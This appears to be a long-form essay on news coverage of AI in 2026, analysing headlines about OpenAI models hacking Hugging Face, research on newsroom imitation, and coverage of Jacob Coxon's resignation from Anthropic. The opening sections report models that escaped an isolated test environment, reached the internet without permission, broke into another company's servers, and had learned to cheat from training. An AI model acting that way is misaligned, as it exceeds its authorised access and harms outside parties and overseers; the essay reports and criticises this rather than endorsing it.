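
Newsrooms left the partnership out of their headlines. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) was the closest to OpenAI's title. Axios's headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), omitted the test, although the story reported the reduced safeguards. Moon's *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (2026), in Engadget, emphasized the models' independence.

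Other headlines used the word "rogue". The Irish Times ran a *New York Times* story as *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026), and the San Francisco station KTVU ran AP's follow-up, by O'Brien, as *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). South Africa's *The Citizen* published Selane's *Rogue AI models exploited zero-day flaw to hack Hugging Face, OpenAI reveals* (2026). (A zero-day flaw is one the software's makers don't yet know about.) Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) began by calling the disclosure "terrifying".

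Of these seven headlines, one mentions the test and none mentions the safeguards. Seven is a small sample, and several of the stories included the missing details. But some people read only the headline, and the safeguards matter when explaining what caused the incident. OpenAI later found that running the models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during this kind of test more than a hundredfold. The models also got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, so the missing safeguards don't fully explain what happened.

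OpenAI's July post did not include the most damaging fact, so reporters could not have dropped it from their coverage. The post said that the company's security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's full account of 26 August, added that one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission as early as late May, and that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. The May sighting is the real counterpart of the testers' report in the invented blackout. To its credit, OpenAI published this fact itself, which gave reporters material for a story about negligence, but most of them had already written one about loss of control.

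Hugging Face also had a version to promote. The company earns its money from openly available models, and it told reporters that it had used a Chinese one against the intrusion after leading American models refused to help. Astral Codex Ten's post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* accuses Delangue of spin for spreading descriptions of this as a heroic defence. According to the post, the hack had already succeeded, and the Chinese model only helped afterwards to work out what had happened. OpenAI's post credits Hugging Face's security team and agents with stopping the activity. Whichever account is right, the story of a defence spread. AP reported that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model "to combat the intrusion", and a caption in Sherman (2026), *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, credited the model with "a defensive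 solution". Material supplied to reporters by two companies with different interests is not an independent check, particularly on points that suit both.

### Whose word was it?

The column in Columbia Journalism Review blames journalists for borrowing AI companies' human-like language, with "going rogue" as its main example. OpenAI's July and August posts don't support that example, because neither contains the word "rogue". Journalists added the word and then attributed it to the company, as *The Irish Times* did in its headline. Sherman wrote that OpenAI had "announced" that its models had gone rogue. In September, TMZ's *OpenAI Announces Even More Rogue Incidents, Said It Doesn't Answer to Humans* (2026) did the same with a disclosure in which OpenAI's own phrase was "unexpected or concerning". Someone at the company may have used "rogue" in a briefing or an interview.

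"Warning shot" also appeared in headlines before it appeared in OpenAI's account. *Fortune* used it on 22 July, five weeks earlier. The phrase was already common among people who worry about AI, so *Fortune* and OpenAI may have picked it up independently. Still, the example shows that a company may adopt the language of its coverage or its critics, as well as supply language to reporters.

The broader complaint is better supported. In July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" and referred to information they could use to "cheat". The August account describes agents collaborating, debating tactics and walking away from the group. Anthropic itself supplied the headline word for the blackmail test. OpenAI's July post also offered a cause and a remedy. It said that safety must keep pace with fast-improving models and that defenders should apply for access to such models. Reporters can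 repeat that frame even if they avoid every human-like verb.

But people outside the company use such language too. Hugging Face had attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent before anyone knew whose models were responsible, and it had no reason to make excuses for an unknown attacker. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told AP that the system had apparently carried out the hack "all by itself". He compared it to a student who slips out of a locked room and breaks into the teacher's house for the answers. Experts inside and outside the company use human comparisons to explain unfamiliar machines to hurried reporters.

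### What else to call it

Critics object to the word "rogue" for two reasons. Davis (2026), in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argues that human terms can exaggerate the perceived threat. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that the word lets companies avoid responsibility. A single headline could have both problems, and a reporter who fixes one won't necessarily fix the other. For example, "OpenAI's reckless test unleashes hacking AI" blames the company but is just as alarming.

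Higgins bases his case partly on later incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into outside databases. He thinks nothing had restricted them from doing so, which makes their behaviour unexpected but not rogue. That distinction is reasonable, and by the same test the July models come closer to being rogue, because they broke out of an environment with restricted network access.

In *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back*, the policy researcher James Lewis suggests "company accidentally miscodes AI tool" as a duller but accurate alternative to a headline about rogue AI. Lewis's version would be wrong for the July hack, because OpenAI traced the behaviour mainly to training that had rewarded cheating and to monitoring that it had not switched on, rather than to a coding error. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* goes further and rejects the idea that such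 systems make "mistakes". A reporter who followed that rule strictly would struggle to tell readers that something unwanted had happened.

Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, makes the best reply to the critics. He once saw value in resisting human-like language about AI, because such language can excuse the people who build the systems. But AI labs can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them, and he thinks the July hack showed both. He also thinks arguments about terms are often a way to avoid the subject. That is unfair to Cools, the social scientist in AP's follow-up, whose objection was about who had switched off the safeguards. It is fairer to the column in *Columbia Journalism Review*, which compares the hack to a child working out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. The comparison removes the melodrama, but it still describes a child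 going online without being told to, which a parent would want to know about.

Reporters need a short way to describe a system that does something its makers neither ordered nor wanted. They could use "unintended" or "unauthorised", neither of which suggests a grudge. But the choice of adjective probably matters less than whether the sentence includes something the company did. In all the "rogue" headlines about the July hack, the models do the hacking, while OpenAI only says, blames or reveals, or has its name attached to the incident. "OpenAI's models hacked another company after it weakened their safeguards" is ten words long, two fewer than the headline in *The Citizen*, and doesn't imply that the models had feelings about the hack or that anybody told them to do it. A reporter could have written it on the first evening from OpenAI's own post, though not the version that included the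 warnings from May.

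## Why do newsrooms with their own reporters tell the same story?

Agency copy and company reports explain much of the sameness among outlets that can't afford their own reporting, but less of it among large newspapers and broadcasters, whose technology reporters can ring OpenAI themselves. These newsrooms may still tell the same story because their editors read each other's coverage.

Suppose two national papers each have a reporter on the invented blackout. At three on Sunday afternoon, the first paper posts a story about a machine that ignored an order to stop. The second paper's reporter is still trying to confirm that the supplier's testers had known about the fault for two months. Her editor gets the runaway-machine angle from the rival's headline, rather than from an agency or press office, and asks her for 400 words on it by four o'clock.

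His request is sensible, because missing an important story would hurt him much more than repeating a minor one. If he ignores the story and it becomes the biggest of the week, his boss will want to know why. If he runs it and it fades, hardly anyone will notice that two papers had it. Let *M* be the harm from missing an important story, *R* the harm from repeating a rival's, and *p* the chance that the story is important. He should match the rival whenever *pM* is greater than *R*. If missing an important story is ten times as bad as repeating one, he should match any story with more than a one in ten chance of being important, even though most of the stories he matches will turn out not to be.

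An editor at a third paper then sees the story in two places and takes it more seriously, although the second paper ran it only because the first did. Economists call this an informational cascade, in which people follow those who acted before them and set aside their own knowledge.

### The cablera

Pablo Boczkowski, a communication scholar at Northwestern University, studied imitation in Argentine newsrooms for his book *News at Work*. According to Nieman Lab's *The news we get is McDonald's* (2010), he analysed 927 print and 1,620 online articles between 2005 and 2007, mainly from the newspapers *Clarín* and *La Nación*, and spent time observing their staff. The papers had created a job called the "cablera", who sat in the middle of the newsroom all day, monitored cable feeds, radio transcripts and competitors' websites, and constantly messaged colleagues about what they contained. Those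 colleagues had to produce six to eight stories a day. They ran a risk if they missed a competitor's story, but none if they were repetitive.

Weiss (2011), in a review of the book, reports that hard news (breaking stories, mostly about public affairs) had grown more alike since the internet arrived. The overlap was greater online than in print, and it increased during the day as newsrooms kept checking each other's sites. Print editions resembled each other more in presentation, with the same stories in the most prominent places.

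The growing overlap during the day suggests imitation but doesn't prove it. The cablera watched agency feeds as well as rivals, so two sites could have converged by using the same agency story. *True to Form*, a column in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes Boczkowski's observations at *Clarín*'s website in 2005, where the hard-news desk took most of its stories from agencies, the paper's own print edition and other sites.

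The column also describes a feature desk across the hallway, whose journalists wrote two or three stories a week and had to include at least three sources of new information in each. Journalists on the hard-news desk each wrote six or seven stories a day, most of them in under two hours. The desks belonged to the same company and shared a floor, so the difference in original reporting probably had more to do with the work they were given than with the owner or the building. News of an AI system breaking into a company would go to the hard-news desk.

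The rest of the similarity seems to come more from journalists following each other than from following their audience, although editors can see within minutes what draws readers. Boczkowski compared the stories that journalists put at the top of their sites with the ten that readers clicked on most, and found that the journalists' choices were more alike across sites than the readers' were. Journalists knew that readers preferred sport, crime and celebrities, but kept publishing public affairs stories. His evidence is almost twenty years old, though, and editors today may be under more pressure to act on click counts.

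### Twenty-two minutes

The best figures on speed come from *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017), which draws on 2.5 million documents published online in 2013 by 86 French news outlets, including the agency AFP, and by Reuters' French service. A program grouped documents with similar vocabulary into 25,215 events, each covered by at least two outlets and more than ten documents. The researchers ordered each event's documents by publication time and searched each one for passages that had appeared in an earlier one.

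In half of the events, a second outlet published within 22 minutes of the first, and in a quarter it published within about four minutes, which is too little time to do much reporting. The average was 169 minutes because some stories spread slowly. Some of the speed came from several sites posting AFP's text automatically, and outlets followed agencies faster than they followed one another.

Only 32.6 percent of the text in these events was original, but much of the copied text came from news agencies, whose customers pay for the right to use it. Without the agency text, an average of 15.9 percent of an article repeated other outlets word for word. That figure is more relevant here, though it could be too low or too high. The program ignored shared passages shorter than 100 characters and any rewording, so it missed cases where an editor asked for the same story in new words. It also counted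 a site as copying if it printed the same paragraph of a press release later than another site did. Press releases and similar public information were common, since about 84 percent of the events began with something that no outlet had uncovered by itself, such as a government or company announcement.

The figures also leave out the two-thirds of documents that didn't belong to any event. Many of these were local stories, one-off reports or opinion pieces. So it would be wrong to say that two-thirds of French online news was copied.

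Faster articles tended to contain more copied text. About 26 percent of the text was original in the fastest twentieth of articles, compared with about 40 percent in the slowest. Excluding the news agencies, outlets named the competitor they had copied in only 3.4 percent of documents.

Readers rewarded original work to some extent. When Cagé and colleagues compared articles about the same event, an article with 50 percentage points more original text got about 40 percent more shares on Facebook and, by their estimate, 45 percent more readers. Original text made up about a third of the content but between 45 and 61 percent of what people read. The researchers estimated readership from social media shares, using data from *Le Monde* to convert one into the other, and original articles may also have been better in ways the program couldn't see. (Cagé joined AFP's board in 2015, as the paper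 discloses.)

The Argentine workloads may help explain why newsrooms copy even though originality attracts readers. A journalist on *Clarín*'s hard-news desk produced at least ten times as many stories in a week as one on the feature desk. Even if a fully original article drew two or three times as many readers as a copied one, ten copied articles would draw more in total. The comparison is rough, since it combines evidence from two countries and counts only readers in the short term. But it shows how a newsroom that knows its readers prefer original reporting could still attract more readers for the same work by copying.

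### Who follows whom

Researchers call the influence of one outlet's coverage on another's "intermedia agenda setting". According to *A network perspective on intermedia agenda-setting* (2020), earlier studies found that highly regarded outlets influence their peers, and one explanation is that journalists consider the major outlets better judges of what is newsworthy. The French data fit this explanation fairly well. Outlets took longest to follow a story when an online-only site had broken it, perhaps because they trusted such sites less and waited for someone else to confirm it.

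In *When it Rains, it Pours*, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023) looked for the same pattern in the biggest stories. They searched for "media storms" in 4.2 million articles published by 815 mostly American outlets between April 2020 and December 2021. A story counted as a storm if coverage lasted at least a week and at least five outlets each devoted 3 percent or more of their articles to it over three days. They found 98 storms, which on average lasted 15 days and involved 76 outlets.

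To trace influence, Litterer and colleagues noted when each outlet first covered a storm and credited every outlet that had covered it in the previous two days. No outlet was consistently first, though the public broadcasters PBS and NPR and the website Yahoo News scored highly. Reliable national outlets tended to publish before local and less reliable ones. But a high score doesn't prove influence, because a large site that posts agency stories within minutes would score highly even if no editor elsewhere ever looked at it. The researchers say their results are only correlations.

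Reporters on a specialist subject can also arrive at the same story without copying each other's articles. The people who cover AI for large outlets go to the same briefings and call many of the same researchers. Two of them may leave a round table with the same angle because they heard each other's questions. Comparing timestamps or text would not reliably detect this.

### Which AI stories win

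When newsrooms copy one another, they multiply the stories that editors already think are worth covering. Journalism researchers call the qualities editors look for "news values". One is conflict, such as Sam Altman against Elon Musk, or a company against its former employee. Editors also value famous names and novelty, so they prefer a warning from a Turing Award winner to the same warning from a lecturer, and the first AI system to do something to the fiftieth. Large numbers draw them to forecasts of millions of lost jobs. A story with all of these qualities is also easy for a rival newsroom to match, because its reporters can rewrite it from what is already public.

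A story's subject also affects how widely it spreads. In the American data, politics, policing, court cases and natural disasters made up a larger share of storm coverage than of other coverage, while sport and entertainment made up a smaller share. In France, nearly a third of events were about politics, 29 percent about the economy and 23 percent about crime, while very few were about science and technology. An AI story therefore probably spreads best when newsrooms can cover it as something other than science. The Hugging Face hack could run as a crime or business story, for example, while a paper on why models exploit flaws in their training could run only as a science story.

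Slow harms get little coverage. Imagine that a benefits office uses software that wrongly turns down two extra applicants in every hundred. Over five years, this might hurt more people than the blackout did, but it doesn't happen on any particular evening. In the editor's sum, *M* is close to zero every night, because no rival is about to run the story and nobody will ask him on Monday why he missed it. Pollution from data centres and the gradual loss of entry-level jobs have the same problem. This may be one reason so few AI stories mention climate change, though a reporter's lack of interest would also explain the low number.

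However, a slow harm can become tied to a date. Thirteen of the 98 American storms peaked on or after day 15, and eight of those were about something with an expected climax, such as a trial, an election or a vote in Congress. If a rejected applicant sues the benefits office, every newsroom can use the day of the verdict to cover five years of mistakes. When a storm began, the outlets covering it also raised their other coverage of the same topic by about one percentage point. So a frightening AI incident might help a reporter who has been trying for months to get the benefits story into the paper, as long as her editor thinks the two are about the same topic.

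### Do language models add to it?

Language models could make newsrooms' stories even more alike. A newsroom could give a model the cablera's job and have it watch every rival at once. If many newsrooms also used the same few models to write headlines and summaries, reporters with different notes might end up with similar wording. But models could also make stories more varied if they took over the rewriting and freed reporters to make more phone calls. There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger. Researchers could test this by comparing how similar outlets' stories were before and after they adopted such tools, using outlets that hadn't adopted them as a control.

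The evidence is better for chatbots that answer questions about the news, but it covers whether they credit their sources more than whether they tell the same story. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on Canadian journalism. Without web search, the models showed at least partial knowledge of 74 percent of the stories from before their training ended, and 92 percent of the answers that showed such knowledge named no source. With web search, the researchers asked about 140 articles from February 2026. About half of the answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text. The models covered paywalled articles almost as often as free ones (64 percent compared with 70 percent), in most cases because they could find the same story free elsewhere.

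This gives some reason to worry, because a reader who asks a chatbot about the blackout may get the negligence story or the runaway story without learning which newspaper chose it. But Bridgman and Owen didn't measure whether the four chatbots framed an event alike, or more alike than the articles they drew on. Someone could test this fairly easily by asking each chatbot the same question and recording how the answers fill in Entman's four functions. So far, neither newsroom tools nor chatbots have been shown to make news more alike.

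### Imitation or a big event?

Newsrooms may cover the same story because it is important. If an AI system breaks into another company's servers, editors should put it on the front page even if they have never seen each other's work. Four kinds of evidence could help show whether newsrooms are responding to a story's importance or imitating each other.

| Evidence | If outlets respond to the event | If outlets imitate each other | Tests on AI coverage |
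|---|---|---|---|
| Time lags | They publish soon after the event, in varying order | They publish soon after particular rivals | Apparently none |
| Quotes and errors | They share facts but make different mistakes | They share second-hand quotes and mistakes | Scattered examples |
| Frames without agency copy | Frames agree only where the facts favour one | Frames follow the leading outlets | Apparently none |
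| The same event abroad | Frames are similar everywhere | Frames cluster around the outlets that editors watch | Comparisons of countries, but not of one event |

Time lags are the easiest evidence to measure, but they are also the easiest to misread because an agency alert can prompt every newsroom to cover a story at once. Exclusives are a cleaner test because when only one paper has a story, its rivals can't have learned of it from the event itself. Only 7 percent of the French events were exclusives, but that is still more than 1,700 stories.

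Shared errors are better evidence that newsrooms copied each other than shared facts are, because reporters working separately can arrive at the same facts just by being accurate. The headlines that wrongly attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI's posts on the July hack are a possible example. Reporters may have copied the attribution from each other, but they may also have got it from AP or a company briefing, so someone would still need to trace the error to its source.

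Yousuf and Habib (2026), in *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding*, made the most direct attempt to separate the explanations, though they studied coverage of wars and climate summits, not AI. They measured how closely 18 English-language outlets in Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria and South Africa followed *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The Guardian* and BBC News from February 2022 to December 2024. Because outlets may simply be reacting to the same events, they adjusted each outlet's weekly coverage for the number of recorded events. Coverage still rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.38 in Bangladesh, Kenya and South Africa, which have smaller shares of world output and exports, and 0.27 in India, Malaysia and Nigeria. These figures depended heavily on which news archive was used.

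Outlets that used more agency copy published up to about four hours sooner, but their attention and frames were no closer to those of the leading four. When the researchers left out every story that credited an agency, the similarity of frames hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that agencies supply the frames, because the categories were broad, such as "conflict", a language model did the coding without a human check, and stories that used agency copy without crediting it were still included.

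The outlets also followed fastest when few of the leading four had covered an event, as you would expect in a cascade. But the more stories the four publish, the earlier their first story tends to appear, which lengthens the measured lag whether or not anyone is following them. Yousuf and Habib then had a language model play the 18 editors and switched agency dependence, imitation of prestigious outlets and herding on and off. Agency dependence came closest to reproducing the real coverage, but the fitted rule amounted to publishing agency copy, and they called the result inconclusive.

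Researchers have come close to running only one of the four tests on AI, the comparison between countries. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a study of Britain, China and India from 2011 to 2022, in which Weili Wang and colleagues found that debates about AI reflected each country's own priorities, hopes and fears. This is evidence against the idea that the technology itself determines how it is covered. It doesn't show that newspapers imitate each other, because those in one country also share a government, an economy and a set of experts. The study also compares years of coverage, so newspapers in different countries were partly writing about different events. A better test would compare how outlets in several countries explained one incident, such as the July hack, in the first few hours, before they had much time to read each other, and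 again two days later. If their frames had converged although no new facts had come out, imitation would be a much better explanation than the importance of the event.

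## How did one resignation become the AI story of September 2026?

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". By the following Monday he had given interviews to CNN, Fox News and CBS, the heads of three AI companies had called for slower development, and President Trump had dismissed the fear as a hoax. Many of the reports include exact times, which help show who acted first and where the reports' material came from.

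### An exclusive, then a post

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted anything. According to a commentary in The Daily Wire, a conservative site, the *Journal* published just before 8 p.m. Eastern time, and Coxon put up his post, which went viral, within 20 minutes.

The *Journal*'s reporter, Amrith Ramkumar, had interviewed Coxon. In the story, which the Greek newspaper *To Vima* also published, Coxon said he feared that AI systems able to improve themselves might be out of control by the end of 2027. He had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its safety work was sincere. But he had concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together.

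His post was harsher. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

There was no press release, but Coxon did part of a press officer's job by giving the *Journal* an exclusive. Like a press release, an exclusive is an information subsidy, because it gives one reporter a nearly finished story with a person, a date and strong quotations. The *Journal* gave Coxon an audience that his almost unused X account didn't have.

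That night Evan Hubinger, one of Coxon's most senior colleagues and the head of Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied in public that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* judged that his reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". Ramkumar made a similar point the next evening in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026).

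### Nine days of coverage

The technology site The Next Web had published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) by 3.33 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, and the article already included Hubinger's reply. At 10.35 a.m., Fortune published *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), which also quoted Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher. Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

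AP's story, Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), was on Newsday's site at 2.53 p.m., about 19 hours after the *Journal*'s exclusive. The Winnipeg Free Press had it within a minute, and MPR News in Minnesota ran it the same afternoon. The television stations ABC11 in North Carolina and ABC7 in Los Angeles published it in the same minute as each other, with the same story number and a new headline that began with "Gambling with our lives". Two days later, the Georgia Asian Times ran the same opening under AP's original headline.

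Coxon spoke to Fox's Bret Baier and CNN's Anderson Cooper on Wednesday, and TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) turned the CNN interview into a celebrity item. *Wired* and *Time* also interviewed him, and the trade site eWeek based a story, Gonzales's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026), on the *Wired* interview. CBS News ran its own interview, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, with a headline about AI growing "smart enough to kill us" and a summary that mentioned *The Terminator*.

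The posts' view count rose so fast that a figure means little without a date. On Wednesday 9 September, PBS News Hour reported more than 70 million views, while Axios reported more than 110 million and later, in *Scoop* (2026), more than 115 million. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) put the count at over 150 million by Thursday afternoon. AP wrote on Wednesday that the posts had reached more than 100 million "people" overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. Fortune and PBS repeated the mistake when they reprinted AP's text.

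Politicians responded almost immediately. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, used the warning to argue for pausing AI development and banning superintelligence, and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. The response was bipartisan, as Fortune's business editor described it, but very uneven. In a count cited by The Daily Wire, three of the 22 American governors and members of Congress who answered the post with calls for regulation were Republicans.

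On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Trump replied on Monday, posting that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. AP's account, published by ABC News as *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), presents the posts as an answer to Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk rather than to Coxon. Trump also used the race frame, writing that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Agence France-Presse's version ran in Luxembourg as RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). The next morning, Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had made the debate personal.

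This gave broadcasters a reason to return to the story, and on 15 September ABC's *World News Tonight* opened with the president rejecting the warnings. Two days later OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, and Coxon was back on television in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). One post alone would probably not have stayed in the news that long. Coverage continued because powerful people kept adding to the story, much as Bennett's indexing hypothesis would predict. Once the president and three company heads were openly at odds, reporters had a dispute among insiders to cover.

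### Seven reports side by side

The table below uses seven reports from different kinds of outlet to illustrate the coverage. They aren't a representative sample, so the table can't show proportions for the coverage as a whole. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) seems to be a reprinted Bloomberg story, since it draws on a Bloomberg Television interview with Altman.

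| Report | Kind of outlet | People quoted | Leading frame | Remedy mentioned | Agency copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal*, in To Vima | National newspaper | Coxon, Altman, OpenAI's chief scientist | Loss of control | Government intervention or a joint slowdown | None |
| Nolan | Business magazine | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks | Race between companies | Tools and rules to slow development | None |
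| Huamani | News agency | Coxon, Sanders, the UN human rights chief | Irresponsible companies | Safety guarantees, a pause and a ban | All |
| The Inquirer | Regional newspaper | Coxon, Hubinger, Altman, Trump, Nvidia's head | Irresponsible companies | Deliberate pacing, a ban on superintelligence | Apparently Bloomberg |
| PBS News Hour | Public television | Coxon's post, Ramkumar | Loss of control | Global coordination | None |
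| Axios | Online news site | Coxon, Hubinger, a new OpenAI board member | Loss of control | A ban on superintelligence | None |
| The Daily Wire | Partisan commentary | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Democratic politicians | Manipulation by Anthropic | Neither corporate nor government control | None |

The first six reports all describe the danger as AI that its makers can't control, and all mention some way of slowing or restricting it. None quotes a researcher who doubts the warning. AP refers to "skeptics" without naming any, and the only sceptic named on PBS was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump.

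The reports differ more on who is at fault. AP's first sentence presents the companies as behaving irresponsibly, which is close to what Coxon posted. The *Journal*'s interview attributes the problem to competition, and Ramkumar told PBS that Coxon "wasn't knocking Anthropic". Bad conduct calls for different remedies than competitive pressure that even a careful company can't escape. Because the insider storyline fits both explanations, it barely counts as a frame.

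Outlets also used the same quotations to tell almost opposite stories. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, from the British left, used Coxon's and Hubinger's words for a straightforward extinction story. The Daily Wire quoted them at greater length to argue that Anthropic was frightening the public into supporting regulation that would hurt its competitors. The computer scientist Cal Newport treated Hubinger's reply as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Because all three pieces share quotations, a text-matching program would rate them as similar.

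Most of the coverage left out some of what Coxon and Hubinger wrote. Of the seven reports, only The Daily Wire's quotes the temporary ban Coxon mentioned in his post. It is also the only one to include Hubinger's caveat that he thinks the risk from present models is low and that his worry is superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Caveats disappeared in much the same way in the Cardiff trial of health press releases. PBS's website carried a shorter version of Huamani's AP story that also left out Sanders, the sceptics and any remedy. PBS may have cut the story or used an earlier draft.

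Some coverage also overstated Coxon's time at Anthropic. He had spent three years at the two companies combined, but only about four months at Anthropic, as Axios reported on Wednesday. AP wrote ambiguously that he had spent three years "at both". Fortune ran Huamani's story on Thursday morning under a new headline, saying Coxon had quit over what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab". This made him seem a much more experienced witness to Anthropic's conduct than he was.

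### What started it and what spread it

The story began with one man's decision to resign, a newspaper's interest in it, and colleagues who publicly agreed with him. No company report was involved, and agency copy can't explain the start, because AP's text appeared most of a day after the exclusive and hours after several other outlets had written their own reports.

AP carried the story to Minnesota, Winnipeg and the readers of a small paper in Georgia, but in a less detailed version. Coxon hadn't answered AP's messages, so Huamani worked from his posts, while the *Journal* and Axios interviewed Coxon. He made two of his most useful comments to Axios, saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors and that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

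Imitation is clearest in the follow-ups. PBS put the *Journal*'s reporter on air, TMZ wrote up CNN's interview and eWeek wrote up *Wired*'s. In each case the second newsroom openly relied on the first one's access to Coxon. The shared wording is much weaker evidence of imitation. "Gambling with our lives" appeared in the headlines of The Next Web, Fortune, The Inquirer and both ABC stations, but all of them could have taken it directly from a public post. MacInnes's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* remarks that readers had seen versions of one sentence across a wide range of reports that week. Everyone was quoting the same two men, so this would have happened even if no editor had looked at a competitor's site.

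A shared mistake would be stronger evidence of copying, and there is one candidate. The 10 percent estimate was Hubinger's, and Hubinger still worked at Anthropic. On PBS, the presenter attributed it to Coxon within minutes of Ramkumar getting it right. Six days later, *World News Tonight* credited it to "a former AI researcher". ABC may have picked this up from another outlet's coverage. But the two men's statements had appeared together in coverage for a week, and the two newsrooms could easily have mixed them up independently.

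### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

Better-known people had said much the same before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignations. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that the world was in peril, made when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew roughly a million views in 48 hours. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and later won a Nobel prize.

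Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had already turned against the industry for other reasons. Opinion on data centres moved from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict construction. People who already resented AI companies were more willing to believe the worst about them.

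That probably helped, but it's hard to say how much. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, so the lack of attention he received is only weak evidence against the theory. But much else happened between February and September, including the Hugging Face hack. Coxon told *Wired* that it was basically timing, and pointed to the recent cases of models escaping from their test environments. Ramkumar thought it mattered that Coxon was leaving the industry and had nothing to gain. But Leike and Sharma had also left their companies, so resigning didn't set him apart. Hubinger's reply is a better explanation. Lichtenberg also counts it among the differences, because a senior employee who was staying had agreed in public and put a number on it.

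He also offers a less flattering explanation. In what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, whatever the evidence, and so more people repeat it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so if that happened here, 150 million views are no reason to trust Coxon more than Sharma.

Small early advantages can matter a lot in a cascade. The Daily Wire reports that officers of several nonprofits that campaign on AI risk shared the post within 15 minutes, and it infers that people with a financial interest in Anthropic arranged the whole thing. Coxon denied to Baier that he had coordinated with any third party. Campaigners who have made the same argument for years need little prompting to share a post like this one, so their speed is poor evidence of coordination. It may still have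 helped the post reach the point where X began showing it widely.

Nobody can rank this many causes from a single case in which they were all present at once. Social scientists would usually compare many resignations, but there have been only a handful.

### The complaint about real harms

A second wave of articles attacked the first. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused the press of collaborating with the technology industry on a work of fiction. He argued that this fiction let reporters chase clicks without confronting wealth and power, while corruption, pollution and harm to workers went unexamined. He also thought journalists had asked too little about Coxon, who later told Fox News that he agreed with Trump that global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed.

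Bode is right that four months is a short time to judge a company and that Coxon produced no documents. He is less fair when he describes Coxon's main concern as software that has become sentient. The post was about systems that can hack anything and acquire real power, which a machine might do without being sentient.

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objects to the standard story that AI will either destroy humanity or save it, because both endings make the present look unimportant. She finds it suspicious that company heads returned to this theme just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. A columnist in Catalonia had made a similar argument on 10 September in Ara's *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* (2026), which describes the overlooked danger as a "low-intensity"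 extinction that has already begun.

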